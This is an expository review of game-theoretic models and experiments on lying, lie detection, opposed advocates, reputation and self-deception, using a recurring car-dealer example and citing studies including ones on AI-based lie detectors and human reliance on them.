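*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) first considers a car market in which every dealer would lie to a trusting buyer, though some dislike lying more than others. Each dealer gains 1 from a sale and suffers a moral penalty, known only to the dealer and below 1, for each lie. Buyers see all past claims and the true quality of the cars, so every lie comes to light.

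Suppose one car in three is good, and buyers think a dealer's moral cost could be as high as 0.8. By Pei's formula, a very patient dealer with no scruples can earn up to 0.62 per car. If buyers knew this dealer had no scruples, the dealer could earn at most 0.33. A dealer who could commit to a grading policy would earn 0.67.

In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, even the most scrupulous dealer sometimes lies. An exposed lie therefore doesn't prove that a dealer has no scruples, and a dealer who has none can lie, lose some trust and then rebuild it. The scrupulous dealer's lies protect the dealer without scruples in the same way that honest mistakes protect the journalist.

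Pei then adds extremely ethical dealers, whose moral cost of lying exceeds the gain. If buyers think a dealer might be extremely ethical, unscrupulous dealers can end up worse off. Moderately ethical dealers can do well by imitating the extremely ethical ones, so they are less willing to lie. Unscrupulous dealers then have fewer chances to lie without standing out.

### How much of the record should buyers see?

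In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) study sellers whose only source of credibility is their public record. In their example, as on the car lot, one product in three is good, and buyers will buy only if they are at least 50% confident that the product is good. The seller earns 1 from each sale, and the buyer then leaves a review that is correct with probability *p*.

To deter lies about bad products, a bad review must cost the seller 1/*p* in future sales, which is 1.25 when *p* = 80%. Sellers of good products get undeserved bad reviews 20% of the time, which costs them 0.25 on average. An honest seller's average profit per product therefore falls from 0.33 with perfect reviews to 0.25.

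Even perfect reviews can't replace commitment. A seller who could commit to how often to lie would call half of the bad products "good" and earn 0.67. Without commitment, a seller will mix lies and truth about bad products only if both pay equally well. The punishment for each lie must then cancel its gain, so the seller earns no more than by being honest.

Best and Quigley suggest a way around this. The seller tosses a coin under a cup, looks at it, and calls a bad product "good" only if the coin shows heads. After deciding whether to buy, the customer lifts the cup and records how the coin landed along with the review. Future buyers can then distinguish lies that the policy allows from those it forbids. With perfect reviews, this gives the seller the full 0.67. The customer has to see the coin because a seller who lied would always want to report heads.

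A website can do something similar by hiding part of the record. It gives each seller a good or bad rating and counts bad reviews over a long period. A seller with too many loses the good rating for a fixed time. Buyers see only the current rating and don't know when the website will next check the count. If they saw every review, they could work out when a seller could lie without losing the good rating, and they would stop believing the seller at those times. Over a long enough period, random errors in reviews largely average out, so sellers who follow the policy rarely lose their good rating.

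In the published version, Best and Quigley (2024) find that coarse summaries can produce the same outcome as full commitment without costly punishments. Whether buyers benefit depends on the website's standard. A strict standard can make sellers almost completely honest, while a lax one can let them mislead buyers so much that buying is barely worthwhile.

### Counting reports instead of catching lies

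The receiver can also check whether a sender's reports are too favourable overall. Suppose a journal editor knows that half of all submitted papers are good. A referee gains 3 when the editor accepts a good paper and 1 when the editor accepts a weak one. If the editor asked only once, the referee would call the paper good either way, and the editor would learn nothing.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, solve this problem with quotas. In every twenty reports, the editor accepts at most ten papers reported as "good" and rejects at most ten reported as "weak". Once the referee has used one label ten times, the editor treats the remaining papers as if they had the other label. The referee now gains most by using the ten "good" reports on good papers, since swapping a good paper for a weak one lowers the referee's payoff by 2. The editor never needs to find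 out whether any particular report was true.

Quotas cause some mistakes even if the referee is honest, because a batch of twenty rarely contains exactly ten good papers. On average, the editor would decide wrongly on 1.8 of the twenty. With batches of 2,000, the share of wrong decisions would fall from 9% to below 1%. Long batches work only if the referee is patient, and the editor must know how common good papers are. An honest referee who happened to receive an unusual number of good papers would look like a liar.

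The sender must also gain more from a favourable decision when it is deserved. A referee who gained more from getting weak papers accepted could give those the "good" reports without changing how many of each report they give. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) gives a similar condition for a reputation for the right frequencies to be enough: the sender must prefer their policy to any other with the same frequencies.

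The car dealer doesn't meet this condition, because every sale earns the same. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows that such a sender can still earn as much as a committed one, even without seeing how the receiver responds. The dealer's buyers would allow 200 "good" labels per 300 cars, as many as the committed chain uses. The dealer has no reason to depart from the chain's policy, but would earn just as much by assigning the labels at random.

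Jain contrasts this with a result by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who find that repetition doesn't help such a sender. They require the receiver's actions to be in the receiver's own interest after every possible history. Jain allows small departures from this, so the receiver can enforce a full quota by ignoring a report that is probably true.

A disclosure rule for US stockbrokers provides some evidence on the effects of publishing frequencies. In 2002, their industry body began requiring firms to disclose what share of their recommendations fell into each category. Best and Quigley cite studies showing that "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total and share prices responded more strongly to them. This fits the theory, although the rule took effect soon after the dot-com crash, which could also have made brokers less optimistic. Receivers may not use such information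 without help, as the investors in the card game with project managers showed no clear sign of using it.

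## Two opposing advocates whose lies are caught only sometimes

A buyer can also listen to someone who wants the sale to fall through. Suppose a dealer calls every car good, and a rival from across the street, who knows the cars equally well, calls every one of them bad. Whatever the car, exactly one of them is lying. A detector catches each lie with probability *q* and raises no false alarms. (The worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations unless they come from a named source.)

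A flag on the dealer proves that the car is bad, and a flag on the rival proves that it is good. The buyer therefore learns the state with probability *q* whether the car is good or bad. With the dealer alone, there is a lie to catch only if the car is bad. If neither advocate is flagged, the buyer learns nothing, because the detector was equally likely to miss either lie.

In the usual example, 100 of 300 cars are good and the detector works half the time. It catches the rival lying about 50 good cars and the dealer lying about 100 bad ones. Only a third of the remaining 150 cars are good, so a buyer who needs 50% confidence buys just the 50 cars that are certainly good and gains 50. When only the dealer spoke, the same buyer bought 200 cars and broke even.

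This result is due entirely to the rival. A buyer who listened only to the rival would buy the same 50 cars, since flags on the dealer only rule out cars that the buyer would refuse anyway. If each advocate makes the same claim about every car and the buyer only has to say yes or no, hearing both is never better than hearing the more useful one. When detection rates are equal, the more useful advocate is the one who argues for what the buyer would do without advice. A buyer who has to name a price, however, gains from hearing both. If a good car is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the mean squared error of the price is 0.167 with the dealer alone, 0.133 with the rival alone and 0.111 with both.

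### When one side's lies are easier to catch

Now suppose that half of 200 cars are good, and that the detector catches 80% of the dealer's lies but only 20% of the rival's. It exposes the dealer on 80 of the 100 bad cars and the rival on 20 of the 100 good ones. That leaves 100 cars with no flag, of which 80 are good. The chance that the dealer is right when there is no flag is

(1/2 × 0.8) / (1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2) = 80%,

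where the 0.8 is the chance that the detector misses a lie by the rival. The buyer should believe the advocate whose lies are easier to catch, because a lie by that advocate would probably have shown up.

The buyer must know both rates to make this inference. A buyer who knows them buys every unflagged car and makes the right decision on about 180 of the 200. A buyer who believes both rates are 50% thinks an unflagged car is equally likely to be good or bad. If that buyer decides on those cars by tossing a coin, about 150 of the 200 decisions will be right.

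The mistake gets worse if the buyer also uses the flags to estimate how common good cars are. The detector flags the dealer 80 times and the rival 20 times. If it caught both at the same rate, four cars in five would be bad. The buyer therefore thinks an unflagged car has a 20% chance of being good, when the真 chance is 80%, refuses all the unflagged cars, and gets only 120 decisions right. More flags won't correct this, because a detector that caught half of each side's lies would produce the same counts on a lot where 80% of the cars were bad. The buyer would have to check the quality of some unflagged cars. Readers of a fact-checker who looks harder at one party's claims could make the same mistake and conclude that the party lies more.

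### When an opponent works as a detector

An opponent may also have evidence. Lipman and Seppi's *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995) studies informed speakers who send messages in sequence and can prove only some of their claims. No detector catches lies at random. The receiver can still learn the truth with surprisingly little proof, even knowing only that the speakers' interests conflict, because whenever the receiver is about to draw a wrong conclusion, one of the speakers gains by correcting it.

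Suppose a dealer states a quality score between 0 and 1. A rival who wants the price to be low can prove that a false score is false, but can't prove anything else. The buyer believes the dealer unless the rival disproves the claim, in which case the buyer pays nothing. Exaggerating then earns the dealer nothing, and understating only lowers the price, so the dealer tells the truth. The buyer therefore learns the score, even though nobody can prove what it is.

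Suppose the rival finds the proof only with probability *q*, and the buyer still believes any claim the rival doesn't disprove. A dealer whose car scores 0.3 can then claim a 1 and receive 1 − *q* on average. When *q* is below 70%, that is more than the 0.3 the dealer would receive for telling the truth. The rival now acts as a lie detector that sometimes fails, so a buyer who allows for missed lies is in the same position as the buyer in Dziuda and Salas's market.

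All this depends on lies being easier to attack than truths. If a rival could say "that's false" without proof, he would say it about every car, and the buyer would learn nothing from the objection.

One remedy is to penalize unfounded challenges. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* reports an experiment in which a buyer announced how much a good was worth and the seller could challenge the announcement. In such schemes, later steps are meant to make a challenge profitable only if the announcement was false. Many buyers still understated the value. They expected sellers to challenge some truthful high announcements and leave some false low ones unchallenged, and they overestimated how often sellers challenged truthful announcements.

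Pessimism like this can raise the penalty needed to keep people honest. Suppose a successful lie gains 1, and opponents challenge 90% of lies and 5% of truths. Under the honesty condition that allows for false alarms, a penalty of 0.12 is enough. If people believe the rates are 70% and 20%, the penalty has to be 0.6.

However, the receiver needs only one side to be honest. In the earlier example, the detector catches 80% of the dealer's lies and 20% of the rival's. If a liar gains 1 from a successful lie and loses 1 from a caught one, lying is worthwhile only when the detection rate is below 50%. The dealer therefore starts admitting that bad cars are bad, and the buyer can ignore the rival.

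### When each side lies because the other might

Opposition can also produce more lies. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two senders with opposed interests who know the state perfectly and report it privately to a receiver, who has to choose between two options. The receiver has no lie detector, but larger lies cost the senders more, as in Kartik's model, perhaps because random checks can lead to fines.

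In Vaccari's example, the state can be any number, and the receiver should choose yes if it is positive. In terms of the car lot, the dealer gains 1 if the buyer says yes, the rival gains 1 if the buyer says no, and whoever lies loses an amount equal to the size of the lie. The buyer says yes if the average of the two reports is zero or more.

Suppose the state is 1/4, so the car is slightly better than it needs to be. If the dealer reports this honestly, the rival can win by reporting just under −1/4, a lie of a little over 1/2 that is well worth its cost. The dealer therefore has a reason to exaggerate. But if the dealer exaggerates enough, the rival gives up and tells the truth, which makes the dealer's costly lie unnecessary. So neither side can settle on a single report. In equilibrium each tells the truth half the time, even though the truth favors the dealer. The rest of the time,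 the dealer reports something between 1/4 and 3/4, and the rival something between −3/4 and −1/4.

The same reasoning gives the figures for other states.

| State | Each side tells the truth | Buyer decides wrongly | Both sides' lying costs, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 38% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | always | never | 0 |

Advocates lie most in close cases, because a small lie is enough to change the decision. At 0.5, the expected penalty for a lie big enough to change the buyer's mind would equal the rival's gain. If checks were twice as frequent, the expected penalty would be twice the size of the lie, and both sides would be honest from 0.25 upwards.

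Vaccari also finds that raising one sender's lying costs makes the other sender reveal more. So stricter checks on the rival would make the dealer more honest too, because the dealer would have fewer lies to guard against.

The buyer also always decides correctly in other equilibria, such as one where the buyer buys only if the dealer reports at least 1. A dealer with a bad car would never report that much, because the lie would cost more than the sale was worth. A dealer with any good car would, exaggerating if necessary. But this buyer would have to refuse a car that both the dealer and the rival rated at 0.3. Vaccari considers that unreasonable, because the buyer would have to suspect the rival of praising a bad car against the rival's own interest.

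### When a judge sets an amount

Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about opposed parties. Its model also has no detector, and it omits perjury penalties because they seem ineffective. A judge must set a sum, such as damages, that the plaintiff wants high and the defendant wants low. Both parties know the right amount, and a lie of size *d* costs *d*²/2.

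A plaintiff who testifies alone overstates the amount by 1, and the judge subtracts 1. If both parties testify, the plaintiff overstates by 1/2, the defendant understates by 1/2, and the judge averages the two reports. The judge reaches the correct amount either way. When both testify, each report has half the influence, so a party gains half as much by distorting it, and total lying costs fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Hearing both parties therefore lowers the overall cost if the fixed cost of testifying is no more than 0.25 per party.

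A judge who sets a sum can predict how much each claim is exaggerated and correct for it, but Vaccari's buyer can't undo the lies in this way. Because the buyer only says yes or no, the decision flips at a single point, and the two sides compete around that point with reports that the buyer can't predict.

Emons and Fluet find that the order of testimony also matters. If the defendant hears the plaintiff first, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth. The plaintiff doesn't exaggerate because the defendant would understate in reply and the judge would side with the defendant, even though the defendant has no proof. However, the equilibrium in which each stretches the truth by 1/2 still exists, and the parties could end up in either. Vaccari, in *Efficient communication in organizations*, looks for ways to settle a yes-or-no question without anyone spending money on lies. The only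 one that also resists collusion and avoids needless complexity is adversarial and public.

Emons and Fluet mention a blunter scheme, in which the judge punishes both parties heavily if their reports differ. Each party then has a reason to tell the truth if the other does. But an honest party is punished whenever the other lies, and a party who expects the other to lie does best by telling the same lie.

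Emons and Fluet also compare letting the parties choose whether to testify, as described earlier, with letting the judge decide whom to hear. Letting the judge decide is better when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can hear nobody and avoid all lying costs. It is also better when accuracy matters a great deal, because the judge can require testimony and avoid all errors. Between these extremes, letting the parties choose can be better, because they stay silent only when a mistake would be small.

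### Experiments with two senders

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested costly lies with 192 students in Trento. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and a receiver had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the receiver to guess "positive" and the other always wanted "negative". Senders paid for lies in proportion to their size, and the reward for persuading the receiver was enough to cover a lie of up to 96. In some sessions only one sender reported, and in others both reported privately.

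| | One sender reports | Both senders report |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Lying costs per group in each round | 86 points | 182 points |

Adding a second sender roughly doubled the spending on lies without clearly helping the receiver. With two senders, the equilibrium that Vaccari favours predicts that receivers will guess correctly only 62% of the time. They did better than that, probably in part because senders tried to mislead them less often than predicted.

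With two senders, receivers guessed correctly 74% of the time overall, 95% when the reports pointed the same way and 49% when they conflicted. These figures imply that the reports conflicted in a little under half of all rounds. In those rounds exactly one sender was lying about the sign, so the receivers were in the same position as the car buyer with two advocates and no detector. If a detector had caught half of those lies and the senders hadn't changed their behaviour, the overall rate of correct guesses would have risen to about 86%.

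Competition may help more when outright lies are impossible. Albertazzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sheth in which senders could withhold information but not falsify it. Competition led senders to disclose more and left receivers better off.

Rivals who sell different products are less useful for detecting each other's lies, because each may know only about their own product. In *Trust Me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022) ran an experiment with such sellers, who paid a cost for lying. Competition greatly increased lying, and receivers failed to see through the lies.

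Receivers do better if they can question both sides. *What makes communication informative?*, by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, reports an experiment with 225 people in Istanbul. Two senders each knew both of their quality scores. The receiver chose one sender and earned that sender's score, while senders earned money only if chosen. Receivers picked the better sender 49.6% of the time when each sender could send just a number, and equally often when each could write a message of up to 500 characters. The figure rose to 64% when receivers could chat privately online with each sender.

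In the chats, a receiver could press for an exact score or confront one sender with what the other had said. Anbarci and colleagues found that receivers chose well only when the senders' claims were precise and pointed to the same choice, and that chatting made such claims more common. If both senders had simply claimed to be the better one, a receiver would have needed a detector that caught 28% of lies to do equally well.

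## Experiments on how people lie and believe when a detector is present

Without a machine or a fact-checker, receivers have to detect lies themselves, and they do it poorly. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies with 24,483 judges who had no training or equipment. On average the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. These are still the standard figures, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data.

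An unaided person is therefore a detector with *q* = 47% and *r* = 39%. If one car in three is good, a buyer this perceptive should raise their estimate only from 33% to 37% when the dealer seems honest. (The worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations.)

The judges took 57% of statements to be true, although in most such studies half are lies. Psychologists call this truth bias. Receivers in Holm's card game were an exception and disbelieved more statements than they believed. Truth-default theory explains the bias by proposing that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible when lies are rare. If nine statements in ten were true, the same judges would be right 60% of the time, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. People's ideas about how liars talk don't seem to help much. In *I Told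 You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) found that beliefs about verbal cues were associated with how well people recognised truths, but not with how well they recognised lies.

Language models can have the opposite bias. MSUToday (2025) describes experiments in which AI judges watched or heard people who were lying or telling the truth. *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* (Neuroscience News) reports that the models recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, though outside interrogations they leaned towards belief, as people do. The models caught nearly twice as many lies as human judges, but the gap between *q* and *r* was only 5 percentage points, compared with 8 for people, so their accusations were almost no evidence of lying. Newer models may do better.

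Deterrence depends on how accurate senders think the detector is. In the experiments by Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, senders expected receivers to believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. Receivers actually believed 56% and 52%, a gap of 4 points. When a believed lie paid twice as much as a believed truth, 33% of senders lied, compared with 81% when the pay was the same but didn't depend on being believed.

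Mistaken beliefs explain only part of that difference. If the truth pays 1 and a lie pays 2, lying earns an extra 1 when the payoff doesn't depend on being believed. When it does, the extra falls to 0.48 at the true rates and 0.35 at the rates senders expected. Most of the drop comes from the risk of being disbelieved, which honest senders also face.

### Lowering the chance that a lie comes to light

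Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018), in *Punishing Liars*, varied the detection rate and let receivers punish senders. Only the sender knew what each of three options would pay the two players. The sender recommended one to the receiver, claiming it was the best for the receiver. If the receiver accepted the recommendation, both players were paid according to that option. Otherwise, the computer picked one of the other two at random.

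A receiver who accepted a lie and later discovered it could cut the sender's earnings to €2 at no cost. Lies were revealed 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the time, and everyone knew the rate. There were 30 to 32 senders at each rate, all students in Castellón, Spain. Another 72 senders formed a comparison group, in which lies were always revealed but receivers couldn't punish the sender. Each sender chose a message for each of three sets of payoffs, and then each pair played once. The table shows how many senders lied. The figures for the three lower detection rates are converted from the published regression results.

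| Chance that a lie comes to light | Lie gains €1, costs receiver €1 | Lie gains €1, costs receiver €10 | Lie gains €10, costs receiver €10 | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no punishment | 69% | 63% | 86% | 33% |
| 100% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 13% | 22% | 34% | 78% |
| 25% | 43% | 60% | 77% | 70% |
| 10% | 23% | 33% | 73% | 63% |

The threat of punishment greatly reduced lying, and halving the detection rate made no clear difference. Behnk and colleagues conclude that organisations could monitor far less without losing much honesty, although a moderate rate seemed to work worse than a low one.

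The odd dip at 25% is weak evidence, because there were only 30 senders at each detection rate. Only one of the three sets of payoffs shows a difference between 25% and 10% that is larger than chance would usually produce. When the two lower detection rates are pooled, the lying rates for the three sets are 33%, 47% and 75%, compared with 13%, 21% and 32% for the two higher detection rates. In the pooled data, less detection led to more lying, as the theory predicts, and the increase was largest where a lie paid €10.

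Senders were still more honest than they would have been if they cared only about money. If receivers accept every message and punish every lie they discover, the honesty condition from the first section implies that lying for an extra €1 stops paying at a detection rate of 25%, and lying for an extra €10 at 77%. At a rate of 50%, the larger lie would earn €8.50 on average, compared with €5 for an accepted truth, yet two-thirds of senders told the truth. Allowing for rejected messages narrows this gap, but lying still earns more.

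A dislike of lying can't be the whole explanation, since most of the comparison group lied even though the receiver would always find out. Senders also didn't think harder about punishment when detection was less likely; the share who gave it much thought fell from 77% at a detection rate of 100% to 40% at a rate of 10%. Behnk and colleagues suggest that people expect punishment to hurt more than the loss of money alone would, and that people may also overweight small probabilities.

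Receivers punished only seven of the 15 accepted lies they discovered, although punishing was free. Senders played a single round and couldn't learn that lies often went unpunished, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stayed honest over more rounds. The result may also depend on punishment being free and severe. In several earlier experiments that Behnk and colleagues review, punishing cost the receiver money or did the liar little harm, and the threat alone didn't reduce lying.

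Trust rose with the power to punish and showed no clear decline as detection became rarer. Even at the 25% detection rate, where most senders lied on average, receivers earned about €0.75 more by accepting a recommendation than by rejecting it, because a rejection could lead to the option that paid both players only €3.

An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Disclosure Probabilities in an Experimental Deception Game*, includes another group without punishment, in which receivers learned the truth half the time. These receivers accepted 48% of recommendations, while those who always learned the truth accepted 33%. Exposing lies without punishing them evidently didn't make receivers more trusting.

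### When a flag costs the sender nothing

In Behnk's game the receiver learned about a lie only after acting on it, so detection could deter the sender from lying but couldn't inform the receiver's decision. Min and Ederer's prediction is about games where the receiver sees a flag before deciding and the flag carries no penalty. The closest to a direct test is Samad and Rentschler's experiment, described earlier, in which senders did not lie more as the detection rate rose from zero to 75%.

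Senders in that experiment met a new receiver in each of the 20 rounds, so they had some chance to learn. But the predicted strategy works only if receivers guess "red" when they are exactly 50% sure. In the experiments by Nguyen and by Au and Li, only about half of such receivers did what the sender wanted.

If the detector catches half of all lies and a sender lies about every blue ball, receivers who hear an unflagged "red" should be 50% sure that the ball is red. The sender wins 67% of rounds if they all guess red, but only 33% if half of them do. If the sender lies about half the blue balls, receivers should be 67% sure, and the sender wins 50% of rounds if they all guess red. With real receivers, lying less than the theory predicts may therefore have been more profitable. Having a computer play the receiver using Bayes' rule would help to separate this explanation from a dislike of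 lying.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test of Dziuda and Salas's market, where better detection should first make dealers with cars of middling quality honest. The nearest evidence is the card game with project managers, who avoided claims that a single card could disprove. In an earlier version of that study, Tergiman and Villeval concluded that people care more about the consequences of being caught than about the lie itself. This conclusion fits the behaviour in Castellón and the appeal of evasive answers that nobody can prove to be lies.

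Detection can inform receivers even when senders can adapt to it. In a 2023 version of their card experiment, Burdea and colleagues added games in which receivers couldn't check either card, and found that being able to check one helped receivers.

### Who listens to a lie-detection algorithm

In the models, the receiver always sees the flag and uses it correctly. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie Detection Algorithms Disrupt the Social Dynamics of Accusation Behavior*, tested whether real people do the same. They asked participants to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. They then trained a small language model on 1,536 of these statements. It flagged 81% of the false statements but also 47% of the true ones.

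Another 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies, and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. One group had no algorithm, and one saw the algorithm's verdict automatically. The other two could buy the verdict for £0.05, but the researchers withheld it from one of these groups and refunded the money. The second and third columns of the table are calculated from the published accusation rates and the share of accusations that were right.

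| | Statements called lies | Lies caught | Truths called lies | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| The algorithm's own verdicts | 64% | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Judges without the algorithm made far fewer accusations than there were lies, and most of those accusations were wrong. Showing everyone the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the share of lies caught while barely increasing false accusations. Selling the verdict increased both the share of lies caught and false accusations.

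Only about a third of judges asked to see the algorithm's verdict. Those who did were more likely to think that the algorithm was better than an average person or than themselves, and that it made few false accusations. How guilty judges would feel about a wrong accusation made no difference to whether they asked. Those who asked weren't clearly more accusatory by nature either. When the researchers withheld the verdict, they accused 28% of the time and the other judges 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

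People who bought the verdict followed it 88% of the time, making an accusation in 85% of cases when it was "lie" and in 6% when it was "truth". Judges who were shown the verdict without asking for it followed 87% of "truth" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts. Some of this caution was justified, because "truth" verdicts were right 73% of the time and "lie" verdicts only 63%. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that this group's results match what would happen if about 30% of people relied on the algorithm and the rest ignored it.

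The buyers judged 58% of statements correctly, compared with 49% for those who asked and were refused. That improvement was worth slightly less than the £0.05 they had paid. If they had always followed the algorithm, they could have expected to be right about 67% of the time.

The writers finished their statements before the judging began, so this experiment measures how receivers use a detector, not how senders respond to one. But its results give a rough idea of how large a penalty would be needed to deter lying. If every judge followed the algorithm, a penalty of 0.57 times the gain from a successful lie would deter lying. With the judges who saw the verdict automatically, the penalty would have to be 4.9 times the gain. When judges could buy the verdict, they accused liars and honest writers almost equally often, so almost no penalty would have been large enough to deter lying.

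### Relying on a detector of unknown quality

Judges in that experiment also didn't know how accurate the algorithm was. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people do know. They used transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. For each of five transcripts, participants guessed which contestant was truthful and could then switch to an AI adviser's guess.

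The researchers selected the adviser's guesses so that it was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. The best adviser improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know its accuracy did worse than they had on their own, while those who knew relied on it less and avoided this drop. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected AI to be better than these advisers were.

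Comparisons between advisers are less reliable, because each came with different transcripts. Participants did worse than chance on the worst adviser's transcripts even before seeing its guesses, so those transcripts may have been harder. This problem doesn't affect the results on disclosing an adviser's accuracy.

Even bad advice can be useful to someone who knows how accurate it is. If an adviser picks the right contestant only 20% of the time, a participant with no other information should rule out that contestant and choose between the other two, which gives a 40% chance of being right. The theory assumes that people make this kind of correction, but they can do so only if they know the error rate.

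### What a missing warning does to belief

In Min and Ederer's model, the sender lies more when detection improves because receivers find unflagged lies more believable. Pennycook and colleagues' experiments on the implied truth effect, described in the first section, test the receivers' reaction by itself. In the first experiment, belief in untagged headlines barely rose. If receivers react this weakly, a sender gains little credibility from the detector and has little room to lie more.

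The effect was clearer in the second experiment, but that experiment measured willingness to share rather than belief. The researchers also chose all the headlines, so neither experiment can show whether a publisher who knew about the effect would print more false stories.

### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Nyhan and Reifler tested deterrence outside the laboratory. Before the November 2012 elections, they sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine US states, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. These legislators were later less likely than others to receive a negative rating from a fact-checker or to have their accuracy questioned in public.

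The letters made the risk of being caught more noticeable without changing how often anyone checked the legislators' claims, so the result supports the idea that deterrence depends on the perceived detection rate. But few legislators in any group had their accuracy challenged, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. The measure also covers only statements that somebody challenged, so legislators who spoke less or made vaguer claims would appear to improve as much as those who stopped saying false things.

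Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio later worked with an Italian fact-checking organisation and found that politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a negative fact-check. These politicians were responding to having been caught, not just to a warning.

Other evidence suggests that being caught in a falsehood does politicians little harm. Min and Ederer cite research by Nyhan and colleagues in which fact-checks had little effect on how people rated candidates or voted. They also cite a 2023 report by Kao and Bengani that X's system for flagging false content had not stopped accounts from repeating debunked claims and gaining followers. Politicians who respond to fact-checkers may overestimate the punishment, as the senders in Castellón did. If so, they could become less careful once they notice how little voters react.

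## Self-deception as a way to lie without showing it

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976, in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that natural selection may favour self-deception. If people detect lies through signs that the speaker knows he is lying, a speaker who believes the falsehood gives no such signs. For example, a car dealer who has talked himself into thinking that a rusty car is sound can praise it without looking nervous, because he isn't hiding anything. But he also acts on the false belief, and may pay too much for the next rusty car at auction.

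This dealer isn't lying by the definition used so far, because he believes what he says. Philosophers disagree about almost everything else in how to define self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition, in which a motive or emotion leads a person to hold a false belief despite evidence against it, and the person may sometimes act as if aware of the truth.

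### What self-deception saves and what it costs

In most of the earlier models the sender knows the facts, so it does not matter how a detector catches a lie, but it does matter when senders can deceive themselves. A buyer who studies the dealer's face is looking for insincerity, while a mechanic who inspects the car finds the rust whatever the dealer believes.

Suppose a detector of insincerity flags conscious lies at a rate *q* and sincere statements at a rate *r*. A self-deceived dealer seems sincere, so the detector flags him at the lower rate. Separately, the facts expose a false statement with probability *f*. As before, an uncaught falsehood gains the dealer *g* and a caught one costs *P*. Write *C* for the cost of the dealer's own mistakes. Self-deception is then better than conscious lying if

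(*q* − *r*)(1 − *f*)(*g* + *P*) > *C*.

The left-hand side is the detection avoided times the total loss from getting caught. It grows with *q* and shrinks with *f*, because hiding insincerity is pointless if the facts will come out anyway. Self-deception also has to be better than telling the truth, which requires

(1 − *r*)[(1 − *f*)*g* − *fP*] > *C*.

The detection rate *q* doesn't appear in this second condition. The table shows the highest cost of mistakes at which self-deception beats both alternatives when *g* and *P* are both 1. The unaided listener has the average accuracy given in the previous section, with *q* = 47% and *r* = 39%. (These and the other worked figures in this section are the reference's own calculations.)

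| Chance that the facts expose a false statement | Unaided listener | Detector with *q* = 90%, *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The better detector makes conscious lying unprofitable, but it leaves much more room for self-deception. Checks against the facts reduce that room, and at 50% they remove it. The comparison only describes what evolution, or learning from experience, would tend to favour, since people don't choose their beliefs by calculation.

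Checking statements against the facts works less well if people forgive honest mistakes. If the dealer's penalty for a sincere but false statement were only 0.25 when the facts came out, the facts would have to come out 80% of the time to rule out self-deception whatever the cost of mistakes. Perjury law goes further and excuses witnesses who believe what they say. Cooter and Emons's truth bonds would close that gap.

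### Von Hippel and Trivers and the objections

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest statement of the theory. They argue that self-deception hides the signs of lying, spares people the mental effort of maintaining a lie, and can reduce retaliation if the truth comes out. They also argue that it lets people show more confidence than they should, which helps them socially. The journal published the article with commentaries.

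One long-standing objection is that self-deceivers would have to know the truth to hide it, and so would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the mind is divided enough for this, for example between conscious and unconscious memories. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea, proposing that self-deceivers do as well as others when they try to remember something, but that fewer true memories come to mind unprompted. If those memories returned after the sale, the dealer would avoid most of the harm from the false belief.

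A simpler reply is that self-deception often doesn't require two conflicting beliefs. A dealer can deceive a buyer by not mentioning that the car was in a crash, and can deceive himself by never looking under it for rust. He then suspects there is rust but doesn't know it, because he avoided checking.

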